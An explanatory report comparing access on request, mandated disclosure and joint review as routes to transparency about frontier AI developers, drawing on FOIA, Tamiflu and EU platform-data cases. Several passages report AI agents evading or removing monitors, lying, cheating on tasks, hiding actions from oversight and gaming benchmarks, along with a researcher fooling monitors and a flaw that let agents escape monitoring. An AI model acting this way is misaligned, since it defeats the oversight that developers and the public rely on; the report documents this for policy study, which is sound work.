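# Transparency for frontier AI developers: access on request, mandated disclosure and joint review

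## What is there to disclose, and to whom?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Laws usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. The companies know much about the safety of their systems that outsiders cannot see. Outsiders can get this information in three main ways: they can ask for it, a law can require the company to report it, or an independent party can examine the company with its cooperation. Other fields have long used all three. For example, companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have had to file accounts since the 1930s, and a 1966 law lets anyone request records from federal agencies.

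### What a developer knows

Much of what a developer knows about risk comes from tests. In a model evaluation, people give a model a set of tasks or prompts and score what it does, for instance whether it refuses to help with something dangerous. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to get round the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role play or repeated questioning. Much of this work stays inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). The public mostly gets two documents. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The company writes both, so a reader of a system card cannot tell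 whether the company ran a test and left it out.

Test scores are also hard to interpret without the training records behind them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game those benchmarks. They would need to see what data the company used and what behaviour it rewarded. Developers have not been forthcoming about such information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an index that scored 14 large developers in 2024 on what they made public. The developers averaged 32% on where training data came from, 31% on measures against risk and 15% on the effects of models once in use. Those scores are two years old, and some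 developers publish more now.

Outsiders have even more difficulty seeing internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during limited use by the company's staff, failed in ways its tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored access. Outsiders know about this because OpenAI chose to write about it, and it gave examples but did not say how many failures there were. If a company keeps a full list of such events, it is in the company's incident logs.

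A developer also knows how well its safeguards work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had a researcher spend several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. A system card can list a monitor as a safeguard and omit both findings. Finally, the developer knows who decided to release a model, on what evidence, and who objected.

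### Three mechanisms

*Access on request* means disclosing a particular record or dataset when someone entitled to ask for it does so. *Mandated disclosure* is a legal duty to report set items, in a set form and at set times, without being asked. In a *joint review*, an independent party leads an examination of an organisation with its cooperation, on agreed terms of access and publication.

| Mechanism | Who starts it | Who chooses the content | Who checks it |
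|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | The person or body asking | The asker, from records that already exist | A court or appeal body can review a refusal; nobody routinely checks the record itself |
| Mandated disclosure | The law, at set times or after set events | The legislature or a regulator | The regulator, if it has the staff and the powers |
| Joint review | The reviewer and the company, by agreement | The reviewer, within the terms of access | The reviewer |

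Voluntary publication is the baseline for all of these. There the company starts the disclosure, picks the content and checks its own work.

Some economists think the baseline is good enough. As the chapter *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* in the book *Full Disclosure* explains, they argue that a firm with good news will publish it, and that customers will then read silence as bad news. Even firms with middling news therefore have a reason to disclose it, so a legal duty would be redundant. The chapter replies, drawing on later research, that firms know far more about their products than buyers do, that information is costly to get, and that people often misread what they do get. With AI, there is also the problem that silence looks suspicious only if readers know what a full answer would contain. Cotra complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that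 anyone could verify or falsify.

### One number by each route

It sounds simple to find out how many times a model broke its instructions while a company's own staff were using it.

Voluntary publication already gives different answers about how much there is to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended), along with six reports on events of the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the release, but six is only the number of events OpenAI wrote up. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported other figures from the company. Over five months, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them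 because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation had reached the top level. The periods may not match, but a reader could fairly report six, a thousand or zero from what OpenAI had published.

Outsiders can ask AI companies for information directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a questionnaire in which the non-profit asked companies whether they log all inputs and outputs of their models in internal use and keep the logs for at least 30 days. The institute has no right to an answer. Even an outsider with that right could get only records that exist. If a company never logged the runs, or logged them but never counted the failures, it has no failure count to disclose.

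A mandate can make the company start counting, but the mandate also needs a *defined indicator*, a quantity whose unit, denominator, method and reporting period are fixed in advance so that figures from different companies can be compared. The unit is hard to define. In October 2026 three US agencies issued voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* summarises the definition as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. An agent that breaks out of its test environment clearly counts, but one that rewrites a file its user told it to leave alone may not, and the company has to decide whether such an action is "significant". The denominator matters just as much, since a thousand alerts in ten thousand runs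 would be alarming, while a thousand in tens of millions might not be.

Developers can also have a duty to report single events. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The report must include a timeline, a description of the harm and an analysis of the root cause. This gives the authorities much more detail on the worst cases, but it does not give a rate, and the reports would mostly leave out cases where instructions were broken but nobody was hurt.

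In one joint review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR took 24 of them from public documents, found 18 in its own tests of the models that companies had shared, and got only 2 from the companies in confidence. It selected the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

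The review did not produce the number either. But an outside body graded how serious each case was, and the review showed that in 25 of the 44 cases the agent had both overstepped its task and tried to hide something. Of these routes, only a mandate could produce a figure comparable across companies, and checking that figure would require a reviewer's access.

### The scheme in *Full Disclosure*

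*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), the best-known account of how disclosure policies differ, comes from outside AI. It compares eighteen US and international policies, from restaurant hygiene grades to company accounts, and sorts transparency into three generations.

Right-to-know laws opened up government from the 1960s on, with the aim of informing the public in general. The main example is the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which lets any person request an agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Targeted transparency, which became common in the 1980s and 1990s, makes companies or public bodies publish specific facts in a standard form in order to change specific choices. Governments turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013, *Targeting Transparency*). Such a policy needs a stated purpose, named disclosers, a defined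 scope, a fixed format and a means of enforcement. In collaborative transparency, which was still emerging in 2007, users produce and pool much of the information themselves. The chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* opens with the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, when villagers and health workers in Guangdong spread word of a new disease by email and phone while the Chinese government was still denying it.

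Targeted transparency is roughly the same as mandated disclosure. Right-to-know laws are a form of access on request, but they apply to governments. A frontier developer is a private company, so a freedom-of-information request can only cover what the company has already given to a public agency.

The strength of collaborative transparency is that ordinary users see things officials miss, which makes it different from joint review despite the name. People who use a public chatbot can pool what they notice, but nobody outside the company uses a model that is only deployed internally. Joint review does not fit any of the three generations, and the book's evidence on what works has little bearing on it.

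The book's *action cycle*, its model of how disclosure leads to change, does carry over. A company publishes information. Users notice it, understand it and act differently. The company notices the change in their behaviour, works out what it stands to lose, and changes its practice. The cycle can break at any step. It can also produce the wrong change, which is why Fung and colleagues separate effects from effectiveness. If labels lead shoppers to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but have not helped reduce heart disease.

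Whether users act on information depends on whether it is useful to them, available when and where they decide, and easy to understand. The hygiene grades of A, B or C posted at restaurant doors in Los Angeles meet all three conditions. The safety sheets that US employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do much worse. In one study, workers understood about 60% of the contents, and even workers who understand the sheets often can't easily change jobs or chemicals. Later work is consistent with this. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does transparency improve governance* reports that Fung and his colleague Kosack judged 11 of 16 experiments with transparency in development projects successful, with better results where people had alternatives to choose from or officials were willing to act.

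This is a problem for frontier AI because individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of its effects on society as a whole, as Bommasani and colleagues note. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but someone who stops paying for a chatbot is no safer from an accident at the company that makes it. The people who could use a figure on broken instructions to close the cycle are therefore mainly regulators and legislators, and to a lesser extent large customers and investors. The American Prospect's review of the book listed agreement on how to measure performance among the conditions for success, and AI safety does not yet have such agreement.

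### Who gets to see it

Bommasani and colleagues think public disclosure should often come first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a credible auditor. A regulator can demand more detail than a newspaper reader could use, and can act on it.

Vetted researchers come in between. They include embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, records or staff. How much they see depends on the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded evaluators. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one outside researcher objected that only two of the four seemed free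 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Rivals also read whatever a developer discloses to the public, though it isn't meant for them, and they may be its keenest readers. Fifteen years after the Freedom of Information Act passed, businesses were making 82% of the requests, mostly to learn about other businesses, while individuals and public interest groups made 1%.

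That is the root of the first ground for withholding, *commercial secrecy*, which is the claim that disclosure would give rivals something of value. The law protects such information when it qualifies as a trade secret, under tests that vary with the setting. AI companies also fear that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry what they learn to another, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the pilot review, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive passages.

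The second ground is *dual use*, where information that helps people protect against a harm could also help someone cause it. The same review found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Other developers would want the details to check their own systems, but so would anyone hoping to defeat OpenAI's. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies took down web pages on accidents and emergency plans at factories handling dangerous materials, though people living nearby had good reason to read them. One response is tiered disclosure, which gives the regulator, vetted experts and the public different amounts of detail about the same matter.

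## How does disclosure on request work in other fields?

In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the US Department of Agriculture how much food-stamp money each grocery store in the country received each year. The newspaper got its final answer in 2019, after the request went through nearly every stage the law provides.

### One request, from filing to the Supreme Court

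Companies and foreigners can use the Act too, and nobody has to give a reason. The request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency has twenty working days to decide, or up to thirty in unusual circumstances. Staff search for the records and check them against the Act's nine exemptions, which cover matters such as national security, personal privacy and confidential business information. They black out the exempt passages and release whatever still makes sense on its own. In this case the department released the stores' names and addresses and withheld the amounts.

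A requester who gets a refusal can appeal to a more senior official in the same agency. A federal ombuds office, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), also tries to settle disputes. It responded to more than 6,000 requests for help in fiscal year 2025, according to its *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). OGIS cannot order an agency to release records, but a federal court can. The judge decides the matter afresh, the agency has to justify what it withheld, and the judge may read the unredacted records in private. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can skip the internal appeal and sue.

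The newspaper sued and won. The government chose not to appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court. Companies often get involved in this way. Agencies generally have to warn a business before releasing its confidential information, and the business can go to court to block the release.

### When is business information confidential?

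The case depended on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. For decades the appeal courts had applied a harm test. According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, information was confidential if releasing it was likely to substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

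The Supreme Court rejected that test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's digest of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Act doesn't define "confidential", so the majority consulted dictionaries from the 1960s, which defined it as "private" or "secret" and didn't mention competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The grocers met both conditions. The court left open whether the government's promise is always necessary.

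Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test went too far but wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that secrecy alone can't justify a refusal, since people only file requests for things that aren't already public. But the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that the wider protection could make some companies more willing to give the government information.

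American law now requires agencies to consider harm again, but under a different provision. A 2016 amendment lets them withhold a record only if they can foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about the approval of a muscular dystrophy drug, a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, and found that the agency had shown such harm.

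A British newspaper asking for the same figures would face a different test. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to be told whether a public authority holds some information and, if so, to receive it. The time limit is again twenty working days, though the authority can take longer to weigh the public interest. Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. Even when section 43 applies, the authority must release the information if the public interest in releasing it equals or outweighs the public interest in withholding it.

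A public-interest test lets the requester make arguments that the American exemption does not allow. The newspaper could have argued that taxpayers fund food stamps and that store-level figures help to expose fraud, and the authority would have had to weigh this against the grocers' losses. British companies are better protected when they gave the authority information in confidence, because the Act has a separate exemption for such information that does not include a public-interest test. Judges then consider the public interest only indirectly, as a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

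The British appeal route is also cheaper. After an internal review, the requester can complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can demand to see the withheld material and order its release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

### Volumes, delays and who asks

The most recent figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), which covers 39 central government bodies.

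| | US federal government, fiscal year 2025 | UK central government, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,707,197 | 20,592 |
| Granted in full | 9.5% of all requests processed; 18.9% of those decided on their content | 26% of all requests received; 37% of those that could be decided on their content |
| No record held | 30% of requests processed | 19% of requests received |
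| Delay | 339,671 requests overdue at the end of the year | 89% answered in time |

The two countries count differently, so the table can't show which government is more open. In the US, the share of requests granted in full fell from 16% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* (2025). However, agencies released at least some of the requested material in about 94% of the cases they decided based on the records' content. A partial release can have one phone number blacked out or almost nothing left, and the statistics count both the same way.

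American requesters also wait longer, with simple requests taking 49 days on average in 2025, up from 23 a decade earlier. The backlog grew by 27% in a year when many experienced staff left. OGIS's *Appendix B* (2026) reports a 16% fall in full-time staff across 25 large departments and agencies. Some agencies have tried to reduce their backlogs. In August 2025, the Energy Department told everyone who had filed before October 2024 to email if they were still interested, as Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reported. Appeals rose by 59% to about 32,000, and agencies took 94 days on average to decide one.

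*Asking for more* (2026) reports that requests to British departments also rose, by 21% in 2025, and suggests that people using AI to draft requests are probably one cause. In the first quarter of 2026, exceeding the legal cost limit was the reason for 29% of full or partial refusals by British government bodies. A request for everything on a subject can therefore be refused entirely because of its cost.

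Journalists investigating scandals make only a small share of FOIA requests. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, found in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) that businesses were still the dominant requesters at several agencies that regulate industry, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some firms requested records in bulk and resold them. At other agencies, most requesters want their own files. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all federal requests, many of them from immigrants and their lawyers.

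This is also why the overall success rates are a poor guide to requests for company information. The two privacy exemptions account for 61% of all the exemptions that agencies cited in 2025, while Exemption 4 accounts for less than 1%. Agencies spent about $661 million on the Act that year and collected $2.5 million in fees, so the public pays nearly all of the cost. Some of the benefit extends beyond the people who make requests, because agencies must publish any record that has been requested three or more times.

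Outsiders can obtain a company's records from a regulator that holds them, and they eventually got much of the evidence on a best-selling flu drug this way.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the drug oseltamivir, in case of a flu pandemic. Britain alone had spent £424 million on it by 2013. The case for stockpiling rested partly on the belief that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2006, reviewers working with Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, endorsed that belief.

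In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the review's conclusion about complications depended on a single 2003 paper, which combined ten trials funded by Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in journals. The Cochrane team, led by Tom Jefferson, tried to check the other eight but could not.

The reviewers asked for the clinical study reports, which a company writes on each trial for regulators. A report can run to thousands of pages and includes the trial's plan, its methods and detailed tables of results and side effects. The researchers who wrote the 2003 paper referred the team to Roche. Roche offered data if the reviewers signed a secrecy agreement, and they refused. In December 2009, while the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was publicising the dispute, Roche promised to release full reports, but it sent only parts of them.

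The reviewers next asked a public authority, the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU. In 2011 the agency gave them more than 25,000 pages, but it did not have complete reports for every trial. Roche gave them the full set of reports in 2013, after the *BMJ* had published the company's correspondence with the reviewers and campaigned for release. The whole process took about four years.

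The new review came out in April 2014. It found that in adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no reliable evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia, but mostly in trials where doctors or patients had reported the illness without a firm diagnosis. The effect was not significant in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. The evidence on side effects was clearer than before. For every 28 adults treated, about one extra person felt sick, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved the drug to a lower tier of its list of essential medicines.

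Not everyone accepts these conclusions. Dobson and colleagues, in a 2015 analysis in *The Lancet* that received Roche money through a foundation, used data on individual patients and found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest complications needing antibiotics among patients who took Tamiflu. They concentrated on patients with confirmed flu, the people the drug could help. The Cochrane team had analyzed all the trial participants, partly because the drug might affect whether a test confirms the infection. Releasing the records let both sides argue about the same trials, though it did not settle whether Tamiflu was worth buying.

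### From single requests to standing access

The European Medicines Agency had changed its practice shortly before the Tamiflu request. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked it for trial reports on two slimming drugs, and it refused, citing commercial secrecy. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and found no commercially confidential information in them. The agency agreed to release the reports in 2010, more than three years after the researchers' request.

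The European Medicines Agency later began to publish clinical reports for newly approved drugs without waiting for requests. Under this policy, which took effect in 2015, a company proposes redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them. Publication has depended on the agency's resources. The agency stopped most publication at the end of 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in stages from 2023. Companies have also challenged the release of reports on request. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that trial reports have no general presumption of confidentiality, so a company has to show specifically how a release would damage it.

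Trial reports contain summaries and tables, but answering some questions requires data on each patient. Two research platforms handle most of the requests discussed here. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project began in 2011 with data from Medtronic, a medical device maker. Two outside teams reanalysed trials of Medtronic's bone-growth product for spinal surgery and in 2013 found little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft. Johnson & Johnson later let YODA decide who may see its trial data. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, takes data from many companies and universities.

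On both platforms, a researcher submits a plan, reviewers assess it, and the researcher signs an agreement on how to use the data. The analysis usually takes place in a secure online workspace, and the patient records never leave it. This protects patients while still allowing access, much as the reading rooms for US chemical-accident plans let people consult a document without taking a copy home. But companies join voluntarily and can leave out any trial they want.

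### Platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to share non-public data with researchers who request it to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of children. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, now including ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine.

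A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is established, decides who gets access. That country is Ireland for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Applicants can go to the deciding regulator directly or through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes the file on.

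The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires applicants to show that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of relevant commercial interests, to disclose their funding, and to commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the specific data for the period requested, what risks it carries and how they will keep it safe. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a *reasoned request*, a binding demand for the data, or to tell the applicants why it won't. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.

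The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so on only two grounds. One is that it does not have the data. The other is that giving access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator then considers whether the platform has substantiated the weakness, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce that risk. Commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers see the data, for instance by keeping it in a secure environment, but not an automatic ground for refusal. If the platform loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator need not take part, and the regulator's decision stands if the talks fail. The platform can also go to court.

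These rules on secrecy are stricter towards companies than Exemption 4, since a habit of keeping data private would not be enough to justify withholding it. So far they have had little chance to work. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. Their application was refused on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed on five of seven counts, including security, the justification for the data and proof that they were researchers. They work full time at Dutch universities, but had sent documents in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use.

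The two researchers mostly blame their own preparation, because they treated the application like a bid for research funding. They now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Their experience still counts against the system, because both had helped with policy work on Article 40. If they could not meet the standard, a small team without legal support is unlikely to.

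Later applicants have fared no better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an EU official as saying that nobody had obtained access by then. Four months later, regulators had still approved none, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, whose conference talk Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. All the known delay has therefore come at the vetting stage. No platform has yet had a request to object to, so the test for trade secrets remains untried.

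Article 40 also lets researchers apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. X's handling of these applications shows why it matters who vets them. A group of researchers tracked applications to X and found that it did not grant direct access in any of the cases they recorded. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X either rejected applicants outright or repeatedly sent them further questions. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this kind of access, and accepted its plan to improve in July 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* (2026), X has promised free access and faster decisions, and has six months to carry out the plan before an outside audit.

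### What makes a right to ask work

The success of disclosure on request depends largely on whether the requester can identify a specific record, whether the holder must answer by a set date, and whether someone independent can read what the holder wants to withhold.

The Tamiflu reviewers knew that each trial had a study report because regulators require one, whereas researchers using Article 40 often have to guess what data a platform stores. The Commission's rules therefore require platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the existing ones as superficial. Guessing is also risky under freedom-of-information laws, where a vague request leads to a search that finds nothing or costs too much. Requests about frontier AI will face the same difficulty, as outsiders know less about what companies record.

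Deadlines help mainly when missing one has a consequence. Roche had no deadline and took four years. US agencies have one and miss it hundreds of thousands of times a year, but requesters who can afford a lawsuit can file one as soon as the deadline passes. The Irish regulator decided on the TikTok application in about the 80 working days it was allowed, so the deadline worked, and the applicants knew within four months that they had to start again.

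The appeal body matters most when the holder claims secrecy, since the requester cannot argue about the contents of a document they have not seen. The slimming-drug case changed course when the Ombudsman's staff read the files and found that the claim of commercial confidentiality was wrong. American judges and the British Information Commissioner can also read withheld documents to check such claims. Article 40 gives researchers weaker means of appeal than it gives platforms. A platform that disagrees with the regulator can ask for mediation, which researchers can join only if the regulator invites them. A team whose application fails must challenge the decision under Irish administrative law.

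## What can be obtained on request about frontier AI?

Freedom-of-information laws bind only public bodies, so the public can use them to get only the information that governments hold about a frontier developer. The Tamiflu reviewers could request trial reports from a regulator because drug companies must submit them to get a drug approved. Neither the US nor the UK requires developers to get approval for a model, so officials there mostly hold what the companies have chosen to share.

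### What American and British testers hold

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that five large developers had signed up and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards and that some testing can take place in classified settings. A Freedom of Information Act request for the results would probably fail under Exemption 1, which covers classified national security information, or Exemption 4, since companies keep such results private.

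CAISI has published some evaluations without being asked. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office credits it with a leading public role in comparing Chinese models with American ones, but also cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined the unit in. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on the same report, describes an order to stop publication altogether.

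Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on goodwill, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Two requests to its parent department, neither of them for test results, have produced some information about events and meetings. In September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only AISI conference in San Francisco, including the budget, the guests and how AISI chose them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a partial disclosure a week later. In April 2025 another requester asked for briefings and notes from the technology secretary's meetings with companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The department's *Response* (2025) was also a partial disclosure and took nearly twice the standard twenty working days.

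The government has been unwilling even to name the models it tests. In January 2026 a minister was asked in a written parliamentary question whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He replied that the government gives no running commentary because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a site that republishes such questions. According to a later answer on Parallel Parliament, the government has published its general cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

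In September, however, the government did name a tested model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This makes it harder to argue that naming a tested model always does commercial harm. But Anthropic's refusal gives AISI a reason to be cautious about what it releases, since a developer that objects can withhold its next model.

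### The request for the White House framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the final framework, the thresholds for covered models or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to them.

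The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also demanded a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The group asked for expedited processing because Congress might have to vote on a related law by 30 September. It received no documents and sued on 1 September, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

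The lawsuit produced a quick response, though not a very useful one. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, which the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the index:

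| Records withheld | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages in all | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

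The index listed nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse, though Protect Democracy had asked for them.

A court could still reject some of these claims. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information. A White House spokesperson had argued that the administration need not broadcast material just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That argument may explain why the White House doesn't publish the framework, but it isn't a ground for refusing a request. The privilege for internal deliberation normally covers drafts and advice rather than finished policy, although a separate privilege for presidential communications is broader.

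The claim over the partners' names looks stronger. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which most companies keep private, as the ruling in the grocers' case requires. It would still have to show foreseeable commercial harm. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these points by early November.

Even a total refusal can reveal information. The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, so officials were clearing outsiders for early access more than a month before the date on the framework. But reporters with sources learned more about the framework's content. On 4 August, before Protect Democracy had filed its request, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities it covers.

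### California's exemption

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts some of the most useful records from public records requests. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, the most serious kinds of failure, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal deployment. The law exempts these reports and summaries, along with certain whistleblower reports, from the state's Public Records Act. The office can therefore refuse a journalist's request for an incident report without weighing the public interest.

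Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, so it may not show which company had which failure.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since companies may report more frankly if rivals and attackers can't read the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. But the exemption stops outsiders from checking whether the state verifies anything. California could have let officials redact each report and release it after a delay.

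### Officials who can demand answers

Some officials don't have to rely on goodwill. Their powers differ in scope, and none gives the public a right to see the answers.

| Who may ask | For what | Penalty for refusal | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Documents and other information needed to check compliance; access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | What the Commission decides to publish |
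| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, testimony and written answers about business practices | A court can order compliance and punish defiance | Any report or legal complaint, but usually not the documents |
| New York officials, under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025 | The developer's safety protocol, almost unredacted | After later amendments, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A redacted version |
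| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, under agreements with OpenAI | Regular meetings; notice of certain changes | Probably a lawsuit | OpenAI's annual report, but not the meetings |

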